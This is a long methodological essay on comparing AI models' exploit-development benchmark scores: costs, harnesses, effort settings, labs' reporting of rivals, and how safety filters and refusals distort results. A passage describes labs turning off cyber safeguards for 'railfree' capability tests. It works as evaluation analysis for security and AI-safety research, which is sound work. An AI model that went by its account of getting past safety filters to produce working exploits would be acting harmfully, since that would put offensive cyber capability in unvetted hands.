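It is harder to tell which runs GPT-5.5's figures come from. A total of $3,075 works out to $25 per attempt, but Lee and Brumley's paper lists $10 for GPT-5.5 in Codex. The website also lists a coached version of the Codex runs, which reached the top tier on two bugs, and the $3,075 is probably the cost of those runs. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, likewise credits GPT-5.5 with full code execution on two bugs.

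| Runs | Cost per attempt | Total cost | Bugs fully exploited | Cost per exploited bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, main | $203.93 | $25,083 | 18 | $1,394 |
| Mythos Preview, coached | $298.59 | $36,428 | 16 | $2,277 |
| GPT-5.5, main | $51.40 | $6,322 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | $10 | $1,230 | 1 | $1,230 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, coached (probably) | $25 | $3,075 | 2 | $1,538 |

GPT-5.5's coached Codex test cost a twelfth as much as Mythos Preview's coached test. Per exploited bug, it was only a third cheaper, and it was 10% more expensive than Mythos Preview's main runs. Neither per-bug difference means much with so few successes. One more exploited bug would have lowered GPT-5.5's cost per bug from $1,538 to $1,025, and one fewer would have doubled it to $3,075. Lee and Brumley also estimated Mythos Preview's costs from Anthropic's restricted-access programme instead of taking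 them from bills.

These figures count bugs, not successful attempts, so they aren't directly comparable with the ExploitGym ones. Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three attempts per bug on the 18 bugs it exploited in the main runs. That would be about 36 successes, at roughly $700 each.

Averaging over successful runs alone is just as misleading here. Lee and Brumley put the typical cost of a full exploit by Mythos Preview at about $220, less than a third of that $700. GPT-5.5's one full exploit in the uncoached Codex runs cost $17.80, but the whole set of runs cost about $1,230.

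Mythos Preview exploited both of the bugs that GPT-5.5 exploited, succeeding in all three main attempts at each, at an average of $72 and $124 per attempt. If GPT-5.5's attempts at those bugs cost the usual $25, it may well have been the cheaper model on them. Its disadvantage came from the other 39 bugs, which accounted for most of its cost and yielded no full exploits. A buyer with one fairly easy bug might reasonably start with GPT-5.5, but Mythos Preview is the only realistic choice of the two for a long list of hard bugs.

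The Decoder suggests that the price gap means OpenAI could close the performance gap with more compute. We can check this with the break-even slope. In the coached runs, Mythos Preview scored 9.90 capabilities out of 16 and GPT-5.5 scored 5.51, a gap of 27 percentage points. The twelvefold price gap is about 3.6 doublings, so GPT-5.5 would have to gain 7.7 percentage points with every doubling of spending to draw level.

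GPT-5.5's other runs give little reason to expect that. It cost five times as much in ExploitBench's own harness as in Codex, but it reached tier 3 on only 13 bugs instead of 20 and fully exploited none instead of one. The extra cost came from a less economical harness, so this comparison isn't a clean test of a larger budget. A clean test would keep GPT-5.5 in Codex and raise only the limit on its runs.

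## Holding the harness, effort setting and safeguards equal

GPT-5.5's cost differed fivefold between ExploitBench's own harness and Codex, which is larger than the threefold gap in output tokens between Sol and Mythos Preview. An evaluator who finds a token gap between two models therefore has to check whether it comes from the models or from the settings they ran under.

### ExploitBench's three arms

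Lee and Brumley ran the benchmark in three ways, which they call arms. In the main arm, every model had the same harness, tools and instructions. The coached arm added the automatic reminders described earlier. The last arm replaced the harness with the model maker's own tool. Only GPT-5.5 ran in this arm, using Codex.

The table shows how many of the 41 bugs each model triggered (tier 4) or turned into a primitive inside the sandbox (tier 3). Each cell gives the count for the main arm before the arrow and the count for the coached arm after it.

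| Model | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 → 38 | 35 → 37 | $203.93 → $298.59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 → 32 | 13 → 22 | $51.40 → $66.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 → 11 | 16 → 8 | $28.04 → $20.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 → 27 | 12 → 12 | $29.56 → $45.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 → 21 | 10 → 9 | $35.45 → $52.62 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 → 16 | 3 → 3 | $6.49 → $7.27 |
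| Kimi K2.6 | 16 → 21 | 0 → 3 | $5.41 → $7.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 → 6 | 0 → 0 | $0.81 → $2.75 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 → 5 | 0 → 0 | $0.77 → $1.63 |

In Codex, GPT-5.5 triggered 31 bugs and reached tier 3 on 20.

At tier 3, Gemini led GPT-5.5 by 16 bugs to 13 without coaching but trailed by 8 to 22 with it. But Gemini's coached runs also reached the patched code on only 29 bugs instead of 40, which is hard to explain by a loss of skill, since the agent has the patch. Lee and Brumley report about three times as many API failures in these runs. Those failures ended attempts early and probably also made Gemini look cheaper.

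Lee and Brumley exclude coaching from their headline results because some models follow the reminders and others ignore them. A coached score therefore partly measures how well a model follows instructions.

The average scores need checking before anyone compares them. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 capabilities out of 16 with "human hints" and 9.55 without. Both scores match the leaderboard, but the hints were automatic reminders from the harness. For GPT-5.5, The Decoder reports 5.51 with hints and 4.30 through Codex. It probably swapped these labels, in which case 5.51 would be the Codex score and 4.30 the score with reminders.

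Lee and Brumley's paper doesn't list the averages, but The Decoder's average of 5.51 can't come from the main arm. Only 31 of GPT-5.5's 123 attempts there reached tier 3, and only two reached tier 2. Even if those attempts had earned every capability they could, the average would be just over 5. The coached runs in the common harness don't match either, because The Decoder reports two bugs at the top tier and those runs never reached it. Cheng and colleagues say that the only model besides Mythos Preview to achieve code execution did so on two bugs, in a proprietary harness.

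So the 5.51 figure almost certainly comes from Codex runs, probably with coaching. Comparing it with 9.90 therefore means comparing GPT-5.5 in one harness with Mythos Preview in another. The 4.30 figure may come from the common harness, but it could also come from uncoached Codex runs.

### A common harness or each maker's own

A common harness gives both models the same tools and instructions, so differences between their makers' software can't explain a gap in scores or token use. But the same harness may suit one model better than the other. GPT-5.5 did better in Codex, but Lee and Brumley didn't run Mythos Preview in Claude Code, so we don't know how much Mythos Preview would gain from its native tool.

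One reason to test each model in its maker's own tool is that customers and attackers would use that tool. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues ran each model in the tool its maker recommends. This made the conditions less uniform. Mythos Preview, for example, received adjusted instructions in an extra file, although Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical for all models.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the success rate from whichever harness worked best. This is a sensible way to estimate the best a model can do, but the highest of several scores is partly luck. Suppose two models are equally good and each score has a standard error of 4 points. If an evaluator tries one model in a single harness and the other in four, the second model's best score will be about 4 points higher on average by chance alone, assuming independent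 errors. The evaluator should therefore try both models in the same number of harnesses and, ideally, choose the best harness on some bugs and report results on others.

Outside evaluators may also need a model maker's help to set up its tool well. METR (2026) received a Codex setup guide from OpenAI for its evaluation of Sol. A comparison of two models would be less even if the evaluator had such a guide for only one of them.

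The common harness is the better test of token efficiency, but each model should run in the best harness available when the claim is about what an attacker could achieve. An evaluator who can run both tests should report both, because a ranking that is the same in both is much more convincing.

### What the harness keeps from earlier turns

Reasoning continuity means the model can see its earlier reasoning on later turns. Without it, the history contains only the model's visible text, its tool calls and their results. The model may then have to work out again why it rejected an approach 20 turns ago, which takes more output tokens. ExploitBench reduces this problem by instructing models to write a short explanation of their current goal.

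Keeping the reasoning also makes the history longer, so the model reads more input on every later turn. Context compaction shortens the history by replacing old turns with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues used it whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens.

The table shows the size of both effects for the invented run from earlier, with 400 tokens of reasoning in each turn. The figures are based on 300 turns, 5,000-token summaries and Sol's launch prices.

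| What the harness does | Output tokens | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 150,000 | 46.4 million | $29 |
| Drops earlier reasoning | 150,000 | 28.4 million | $20 |
| Keeps reasoning but compacts at 130,000 tokens | 160,000 | 19.1 million | $16 |

If the harness dropped reasoning and the model had to repeat it, the model would write more output tokens than the second row shows. But it could write about three times as many before its run cost as much as a run that keeps everything. So a model with reasoning continuity can look more efficient in output tokens while costing more.

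Compaction also affects the score. Without it, the invented run would pass 200,000 tokens on turn 197, and a model with a context window of that size couldn't continue normally. But a compaction summary can omit a detail the agent needs later or preserve a mistake. Kang and colleagues found that summaries preserved mistaken claims that something was impossible.

Lee and Brumley's main arm had no compaction. They conclude that context management saves time and money but isn't a barrier to capability for models that can read long histories. But their evidence doesn't isolate the effect of compaction, because Codex also has different instructions and ends some runs early.

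An evaluator should use the same continuity and compaction rules for both models and count the tokens used to write summaries. Running one model on a few bugs under different rules would show how much the rules matter. If the agent produces more output per turn and keeps reopening the same files when the harness drops its reasoning, the missing reasoning is a likely cause.

### Effort settings

Each company defines its own effort levels, so "high" from one may not mean the same amount of reasoning as "high" from another. McFadyen and colleagues used "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's, and limited both to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. The models could still use different amounts of reasoning within that limit.

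Testing every model only at its highest effort setting can give a misleading picture of efficiency, because the last few points may take far more tokens than the rest. OpenAI reports that Sol's best score on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, was 53.6. OpenAI's other figures imply a score of about 51.9 at medium effort, less than two points lower.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 plots results across effort levels instead of giving one score. A chart comparing two companies' models should show the tokens or money each model used on the horizontal axis, because the companies' effort labels don't correspond.

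An effort curve differs from the score-budget curves described earlier because the effort setting changes how the agent uses its tokens. Cutting off a high-effort run at 50,000 tokens shows how far the agent had got by then. A low-effort run that ends at the same point may have taken many more turns, with less thought in each, and got further. Evaluators who want the best score at each budget therefore need to run the model at several effort levels.

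Running five seeds on 41 bugs at five effort levels would take 1,025 attempts and cost about $209,000 if each attempt cost as much as in Mythos Preview's main runs. Lower effort levels should cost less, and testing even two levels would show whether the highest one is worth paying for.

### Several agents at once

When several agents work in parallel, as in Sol's ultra mode, an evaluator should add up their turns as well as their tokens. If each of four agents can take 300 turns, the team has a budget of 1,200 turns.

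Output tokens alone can be especially misleading with multiple agents. Suppose four agents split the hypothetical run equally, taking 75 turns each. Together they still write 150,000 tokens, but they read only 12.6 million instead of 46.4 million because each rereads a much shorter history. These figures exclude coordination and duplicated work. If all four instead spend 300 turns each on the same dead end, they use four times the tokens of a single agent and gain nothing.

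Comparing ultra with one ordinary run also mixes the benefits of coordination between agents and extra tokens. A fairer baseline is a single agent with the same total token budget, or four separate attempts with pooled results. OpenAI ran five seeds per bug on ExploitBench, so it could calculate the second baseline from existing data, but it hasn't published an ExploitBench score for ultra.

### Refusals and safety filters

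A model may refuse to write an exploit because of its training. Separate safety filters may also block a request or withhold the model's answer. A refusal or a filter can end an attempt after very few tokens, and scoring that attempt as an ordinary failure will make the model look less capable than it is.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of OpenAI's default filters by running GPT-5.5 with them on. The filters blocked every exploit attempt, 88.2% of them before the agent had made a tool call. The remaining attempts averaged 4.4 valid model requests, compared with 375 calls per attempt without the filters, and never got beyond initial exploration.

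A partial block is harder to notice. Suppose a model exploits 40% of bugs and uses an average of 10 million tokens per attempt. If a filter immediately stops a random quarter of the attempts, the score falls to 30% and the average to 7.5 million tokens, so the model looks weaker but more efficient. Average token use per successful exploit stays at 25 million, so you couldn't detect the block from that figure either.

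Wang and colleagues therefore ran their main tests under access programmes for approved security researchers, which switch the filters off. Models can still refuse because of their training, and the team counted 36 such refusals from GPT-5.4 and 23 from GLM-5.1. These probably had little effect on the totals. At its usual success rate, GPT-5.4 would have exploited about two of the 36 bugs it refused, in addition to the 54 it did exploit.

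Labs also reduce safeguards when they test for dangerous capabilities, because they need to know what a model could do for someone who gets past the filters or has approved access. OpenAI reduced them for its cyber evaluations of GPT-5.6 and gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Sol could therefore score below GPT-5.5 with safeguards on, even though it is the more capable model.

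ExploitBench is less clear about safeguards. Lee and Brumley used the general APIs for the eight public models and don't describe switching any safeguards off. Filters can't have blocked most of GPT-5.5's attempts, because it got too far on too many bugs, but they may have blocked some. That could be another reason OpenAI reports a higher ExploitBench score for GPT-5.5 than Lee and Brumley do.

An evaluator can find most of these cases by reading the shortest failed attempts and checking the provider's error messages. The evaluator should report refusals, filter blocks and API failures separately from ordinary failures. Adding a second score and token count that cover only the bugs where neither model hit a refusal or block also helps. A company choosing a model for its own security team should test with the safeguards it will actually have, because a blocked attempt is useless to it even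 if the model is capable.

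## Reading a laboratory's own benchmark results for its rivals

A company that compares its own model with a rival's knows every setting of its own runs, but it may know little more about the rival's than a published score. A reader can still check the company's table of results, mainly by finding out who ran the rival's model, comparing the scores with the benchmark's original results and with earlier editions of the table, and checking that every column had the same budget.

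### Find out who ran the rival's model

OpenAI's July post gives ExploitBench scores of 78% for Claude Mythos 5, 74.2% for Claude Mythos Preview and 40% for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI says all models ran in ExploitBench's own harness with five seeds and reasoning continuity. It doesn't say whether OpenAI, Lee and Brumley, or Anthropic ran them.

For some other benchmarks, OpenAI is more specific about where the Claude results come from, and the source can differ between rows of the same table. For the Astra launch, OpenAI tested the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. On a version of OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, the benchmark's creators produced the Claude results. On BenchCAD, OpenAI refers readers to Anthropic's system card (the test report a company publishes with a model) for three changes to the test that affect Claude's scores.

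The ExploitBench scores that OpenAI reports for Anthropic's models seem to have come from Anthropic. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* already gave Mythos 5's score as 78% at its launch in June, a month before OpenAI's table. OpenAI gives its own models' scores to one decimal place, but those for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and later Opus 5 are whole numbers, so they may have been rounded before OpenAI got them. Anthropic also restricts access to the Mythos models, so OpenAI may not have been able to run them. None of this is proof, and Mythos Preview's score is given to one decimal place, as 74.2%.

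The origin of a rival's results matters most for the token comparison. OpenAI claims that Sol used a third as many output tokens as Mythos Preview, but it doesn't say where it got the token count for Mythos Preview. Outsiders can't recount the tokens in the original runs, because Lee and Brumley released transcripts only for the public models.

Where OpenAI has no token count for a model, it draws the model's score as a horizontal dotted line across the chart. The line shows only the score, which the model may have used any number of tokens to reach. Although the line spans every token budget, it doesn't show that the model reaches that score at the smallest one. Nor does the point where Sol's curve meets the line show that the rival needed more tokens than Sol to reach the same score.

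It is also unclear who ran the original tests. Lee and Brumley write that they conducted all the experiments themselves, and that Anthropic provided credits but had no involvement in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and passed the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. These accounts can't both be literally true. Anthropic's seems more likely to be correct because it is more specific, and because the Claude models had five seeds per bug while every other company's had three, which would make sense if someone other than Lee and Brumley had run the Claude models.

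### Compare the scores with the original results

OpenAI's ExploitBench scores are much higher than the original scores for the same models. The averages below are from The Decoder, and the leaderboard figures are from a June copy of Lee and Brumley's website. For GPT-5.5, both figures probably come from coached runs in Codex.

| Model | Average capabilities | As a percentage | Leaderboard | OpenAI |
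|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 9.55 of 16 | 60% | 68% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.51 of 16 | 34% | 41% | 47.9% |

OpenAI used five seeds and Lee and Brumley's headline results use three, but this difference can't explain a gap this large, because averaging over more seeds makes a score less noisy without raising it. OpenAI's 74.2% is 11.9 capabilities out of 16. If the first three attempts per bug averaged 9.55 capabilities, the next two would have to average 15.4 for all five to average 11.9. Mythos Preview would need to fully exploit nearly every bug in those two attempts, after fully exploiting 18 of 41 in the first three.

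Pooling is a better explanation, because a pooled score rises with each extra seed. The leaderboard probably pools three seeds. If so, pooling raised Mythos Preview's score from 60% to 68%, or about 5 points per doubling of the number of seeds. Going from three seeds to five is 0.74 doublings, which would add roughly 4 points and give 72%, close to OpenAI's figure. The five Claude seeds already existed in May, so OpenAI could have had a five-seed score for Mythos Preview without anyone running the model again.

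The same explanation does not fully account for the gap for GPT-5.5. It scores 34% on the leaderboard with coaching in ExploitBench's own harness, and another 4 points would still leave it 10 points below OpenAI's figure.

Reasoning continuity could account for some of the remainder. OpenAI reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, Sol scored about three times as high with a sixth of the output tokens when the harness kept its reasoning and compacted its history. OpenAI also says it has previously traced low scores on a public benchmark to a harness that dropped reasoning. ExploitBench is a very different test, so the effect there could be much smaller. But if OpenAI fixed this problem for its own models and took Mythos Preview's result from the original runs, part of the threefold token gap would come from the harness. OpenAI says that every model had reasoning continuity,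 but if Anthropic did the Claude runs, OpenAI could know this about them only from Anthropic.

The number of seeds may explain most of the mismatch for Mythos Preview but not for GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't say whether it pooled or averaged the results.

The mismatch on ExploitGym is small by comparison. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 of 898 instances, or 13.4%, while OpenAI reports 15.1%, which would be about 136. OpenAI calls its figure a peak pass rate, so it is presumably the best of several effort settings. OpenAI also ran the test on a faster service, which should help because GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of instances in Wang and colleagues' test. Chance may also explain part of the gap, since 16 successes is about one standard error of the difference between two independent runs, though repeated runs on the same bugs should differ by less.

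Checking the paper is worthwhile even when the summary comes from an author's company. Bugcrowd writes that GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox for around 50% of vulnerabilities. In the paper, GPT-5.5 escaped the sandbox on at most 2 of the 41 bugs in any arm. It built primitives inside the sandbox on 20 bugs in Codex and 22 with coaching, about half, so Bugcrowd probably used the count for the wrong tier.

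### Compare editions of the same table

OpenAI published new scores for Sol when it launched Astra in September, two months after the July table.

| Benchmark | Sol in July | Sol in September | Change that OpenAI mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 73.5% | 78.5% | None |
| ExploitGym | 33.7% | 30.3% | No six-hour limit |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 79.1% | None |

Most of Sol's scores outside security are identical in the two tables, including those on GPQA Diamond, BrowseComp and DeepSWE. Its scores changed on all three cyber benchmarks that appear in both, so OpenAI seems to have rerun or rescored them. Sol's new score on SEC-Bench Pro is even higher than the 74.3% that four Sol agents working together reached in July.

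The five-point gain on ExploitBench is hard to attribute to chance, because it is about three times the standard error estimated earlier for comparing two sets of five attempts on the same 41 bugs. OpenAI says the September scores are the maximum at any effort setting, which could explain the rise if the July figure came from a setting that wasn't the best. The July post did include such a figure for Agents' Last Exam. Its table gives Sol 52.7%, but its text gives a best score of 53.6%, which the September table uses. OpenAI doesn't say that this happened on ExploitBench, and its footnote about the 300-turn limit concerns only the newer set of 20 bugs.

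The missing time limit can't explain the drop on ExploitGym, since it could only have helped Sol. The loss of 3.4 points, or about 31 successes, could come from an unlucky run or from stricter judging of whether an exploit used the intended bug. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 90 of the flags GPT-5.5 captured didn't count because the exploits hadn't used the intended bug, so a modest change in the judge's standards could easily change 31 results.

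These revisions are large enough to reverse a ranking. In July, Sol was 4.5 points behind Mythos 5 on ExploitBench. Sol's September score is half a point above Mythos 5's July score, but nobody has reported a new test of Mythos 5. OpenAI's one-third token claim, made in June, doesn't necessarily apply to the September score either, because Sol may have used more tokens to reach 78.5%.

A later edition can also omit earlier results. The September table shows a dash instead of an ExploitBench score for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the public versions of the Mythos models. But OpenAI had listed 78% for Mythos 5 in July, and Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 includes ExploitBench among its tests, so the dash doesn't mean that no result existed. OpenAI had little to gain by leaving these scores out, because Astra was ahead of every possible rival score, but anyone who reads only the September table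 will miss how close Sol and Mythos 5 were.

(Copying these tables takes some care. When a browser drops the formatting, footnote 17 runs into Fable 5's ExploitGym score of 28.4% and turns it into 1728.4%. That mistake is obvious, but Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 becomes 17.8%, which looks perfectly plausible.)

### Check that every column had the same budget

OpenAI's July table compares Sol's six-hour score on ExploitGym (33.7%) with GPT-5.5's two-hour score (15.1%) without marking the difference in time. Sol's score is more than twice GPT-5.5's in that table, but it was 1.65 times as high when both models had two hours. Mismatched budgets can therefore distort a comparison even when one company made both models and ran both tests.

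In the September table, Sol and Fable 5.1 appear tied on ExploitGym at 30.3% and 30.4%, a difference of one success in 898. Sol had no time limit, but OpenAI doesn't say what limit Fable 5.1 had. Here is how Sol would compare under three possible limits.

| If the Claude model had | Sol's score with that limit | Sol's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 24.9% (July) | −5.5 points |
| Six hours | 33.7% (July) | +3.3 points |
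| No limit | 30.3% (September) | −0.1 points |

The two scores are a real tie only in the last row. Even this table mixes editions, which is why Sol does worse with no limit than with six hours. It still shows that the missing limit matters far more than the 0.1-point gap. OpenAI gives no token counts in the table, so readers can't use it to compare the models' efficiency.

The column's label is also misleading. OpenAI explains in a footnote that the Fable scores on ExploitGym come from Mythos, which it describes as Fable with fewer safeguards. Anthropic says in its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that Fable's filters detect cyber work and hand it to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on these tests. A Fable customer would therefore get a score far below 30.4%. The comparison is fair in one respect, since OpenAI also ran Sol and Astra without their production safeguards.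 A government can learn something about the underlying models from it, but it's a poor guide for a company choosing a subscription.

### Anthropic's comparisons

Anthropic's May post does better than OpenAI's on the first step. Cheng and colleagues say that Anthropic ran all the Claude models on ExploitBench, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on ExploitGym. Each benchmark applied the same limit to every model, two hours in one and 300 turns in the other. Readers can find the rivals' scores in the benchmark papers.

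The post's wording is less reliable. Cheng and colleagues write that Mythos Preview is one of only two reported models that can frequently exploit the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues' results by target type show which model is the other.

| Target | Instances | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 71 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 27 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 22 |
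| Total | 898 | 157 | 120 |

GPT-5.5 exploited nearly twice as many kernel bugs as Mythos Preview, and when Wang and colleagues repeated the successful attempts with standard defences on, GPT-5.5 led by 8 to 3. These counts are small enough for luck to matter. But Wang and colleagues regard kernel exploitation as an especially important sign of advanced skill, and Anthropic didn't report in its post that Mythos Preview came second in that category.

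Anthropic also says in its post that Mythos Preview outperformed all other evaluated models on three benchmarks. The third is SCONE-bench, which Anthropic helped develop and which measures how much simulated money a model can steal by exploiting smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). Anthropic charts SCONE-bench results only for its own models, so readers can't use them to compare Mythos Preview with rivals' models.

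Judging also differed between companies. For most models on ExploitGym, the GPT-5.5 and Claude judges both scored each exploit, and people settled the disagreements. For the runs that Anthropic did, Claude was the only judge. In the check against human labels, Claude wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits that people had rejected and made no other mistakes. At that rate, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes shouldn't count, and its lead over GPT-5.5 would shrink from 37 to 32. Two mistakes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even if Claude accepted a fifth of the exploits that people would reject, Mythos Preview would still lead by about 20.

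Anthropic's system cards mostly agree with the Claude scores in OpenAI's tables. The card for Mythos 5 places it far ahead of Opus 4.8 at developing exploits and only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. OpenAI's ExploitBench scores put it 38 points ahead of Opus 4.8 and 4 points ahead of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 places it above Opus 4.8 but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploitation. OpenAI lists Opus 5 at 70% on ExploitBench and 22.0% on ExploitGym, 8 and 6 points below its scores for Mythos 5. This agreement suggests that OpenAI copied the numbers correctly, but it isn't independent confirmation if they came from Anthropic.

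### GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos 5

OpenAI has also claimed that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, beat Mythos 5. The first thing to check is what the benchmark measures. The GPT-5.5-Cyber result in Epoch AI's data is on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 old vulnerabilities where a model succeeds by crashing the program. On ExploitBench, a crash earns only the second-lowest tier.

If the claim rests on CyberGym, GPT-5.5-Cyber could win and still be much worse than Mythos 5 at building exploits. The win might not even show that GPT-5.5-Cyber is better at causing crashes. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the bug descriptions are too vague to identify the right bug, and it suspects that the strongest models have essentially reached the maximum score. Near the maximum, a small lead may depend on how each evaluator handled the faulty tasks.

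### Co-authors, credits and restricted models

The laboratories also helped to make the benchmarks. ExploitGym's authors include two people from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and three from Google. The two from Anthropic, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, also co-wrote the company's May post about the results. Wang and colleagues say that the academic authors designed the benchmark and the experiments, while the companies gave feedback, arranged access and helped with some of the runs. Having three competitors on the paper gives some protection, since each would object to a design that favoured another, but not against choices that would suit all three.

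ExploitBench mentions credits only from Anthropic, and they were worth a lot. At Lee and Brumley's estimated prices, five attempts per bug in both the main and the coached arm would cost about $103,000 for Mythos Preview alone. Few university groups could pay that for one model. The credits could influence which models get tested and how often, but they can't have influenced the grading much, because it is automatic.

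Anthropic and its rival OpenAI can both benefit from a high score for Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues cite the model's skill at developing exploits as a main reason for its restricted release, so a high score also supports Anthropic's earlier decision to restrict it. OpenAI has a reason to want a high score too, because matching a strong rival with a third of the tokens is a better advertisement than matching a weak one.

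The laboratories can fairly reply that nobody else can run these models. Mythos Preview was never on general sale, and testing what a model can do without its safeguards requires a version that the public can't use. A score from an interested party is better than none, and without the companies' help neither benchmark would have a score for Mythos Preview.

This explains why a laboratory has to be involved, but it doesn't justify leaving out who did the runs, the time limit or the token counts. Cheng and colleagues describe a reasonable compromise for ExploitBench, in which the company runs the model and the benchmark's authors check the transcripts. Checking can catch a wrongly graded exploit but can't reveal runs that the company did and never handed over, so the number of attempts should be fixed in advance.

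Outside evaluators also depend on the companies. METR tested Sol with access that OpenAI provided, under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR discloses this at the top of the post, so readers can allow for it, but they can't know whether OpenAI would have approved a less flattering one.

### Epoch AI's index as an outside check

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. It puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. The intervals overlap, so I would read "much" with some caution, but the two models rank in the same order on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

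An index like this is a good defence against selective reporting, because no company chose its benchmarks. Epoch AI also did some of the checking that readers of a single company's table would have to do themselves. It asked Irregular whether different laboratories' scores on one of Irregular's benchmarks were comparable, and Irregular confirmed that they were. Epoch AI also calculated the public models' ExploitBench scores from the raw runs.

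The index protects much less against errors in the scores themselves, because many of those scores come from the companies. Epoch AI says much of Mythos Preview's jump comes from four benchmarks: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-bench and the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks. Anthropic says it ran Mythos Preview on the first three. Epoch AI had to take Mythos Preview's ExploitBench scores from the website because the raw runs aren't public.

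Epoch AI's index also appears to compare Mythos Preview's SCONE-bench result on 12 contracts with most other models' results on a much larger set. Epoch AI describes a benchmark of 405 smart contracts and gives Mythos Preview 100%, because Anthropic's May post says the model exploited every vulnerability tested. But that post describes an updated version with only 12 exploits, and the scores for most other models come from a different chart of "all exploits".

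Epoch AI could test how much this matters by recalculating the index without any result that a model's maker produced. Mythos Preview's lead would then depend much more on the AI Security Institute's tests, which include too few network-attack runs to distinguish the model clearly from GPT-5.5.

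## Comparing models when scores reach the maximum or bugs may be remembered

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) first reported GPT-6 Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench in September 2026. The next-highest published score is 81.7%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, from the same month. ("Sol" alone still means GPT-5.6 Sol.) If a second model reaches 100%, evaluators can distinguish it from Astra only by comparing resource use or giving both models harder tasks. The benchmark's bugs have also been public for some time, so part of Astra's score may come from memory.

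### What a score of 100% leaves open

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each bug's score pools the capabilities from five attempts, and arbitrary code execution in any one attempt earns credit for all 16 capabilities. A score of 100% therefore means that Astra achieved arbitrary code execution at least once on each of the 41 bugs. It may have succeeded in all 205 attempts or in as few as 41. OpenAI had adjusted the scoring rule since its previous system card, which may explain part of Sol's rise since July.

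Pooling attempts makes ties at the maximum more likely. Suppose one model succeeds in 60% of its attempts on every bug and another in 95%. With five independent attempts per bug, the weaker model would still exploit all 41 bugs about two times in three. The success rate of single attempts would separate the two models. It also measures spending, since the weaker model needs about 1.7 attempts per exploit and the stronger one 1.05. On SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering test, Astra scores 99.2% within four attempts, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher, but only 88.0% in a single attempt.

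Evaluators could also compare models that reach the maximum score by lowering the token limit until their scores fall, then recording how many tokens each model needs to reach 90%. Lowering the reasoning effort may not be enough, because Astra scored 100% even at the lowest level OpenAI tested. OpenAI calls Astra significantly more token-efficient than Sol but doesn't state how many tokens either model used on ExploitBench.

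When two models both score 100%, the one that uses fewer tokens may not be the more capable. The other may use more tokens because it checks ideas that make no difference on these bugs but would on harder ones. To find out, an evaluator needs tasks on which both models score below 100%.

FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, is hard enough to compare the models without either reaching the maximum score. Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by difficulty.

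| Difficulty | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels poorly predict how well the models do. Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Choosing tasks that people consider harder may therefore not make the test harder for models.

Irregular also estimates that a successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming equal token prices. Astra's list prices are 1.7 to 2 times as high as Sol's, so at list prices a solution would cost between 56% and 67% as much with Astra.

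### How memory distorts scores and token counts

Researchers often publish detailed accounts of old browser bugs, sometimes with working exploits, and a model may have seen them in training. A model that remembers an exploit can skip most of the search, and ExploitBench ends the run as soon as the exploit works. Memory should therefore both raise the score and reduce token use. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have published separate token counts for remembered exploits.

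In this invented example, two equally skilled models attempt 40 bugs. Without remembered exploits, each would exploit 20 of them, using 200,000 tokens per success and 300,000 per failure. But one model remembers exploits for ten of the bugs, including five it would otherwise have failed to exploit, and uses 20,000 tokens on each of those ten.

| | No memory | Remembers ten exploits |
|---|---|---|
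| Bugs exploited | 20 (50%) | 25 (62.5%) |
| Average tokens per bug | 250,000 | 192,500 |
| Tokens per exploit | 500,000 | 308,000 |

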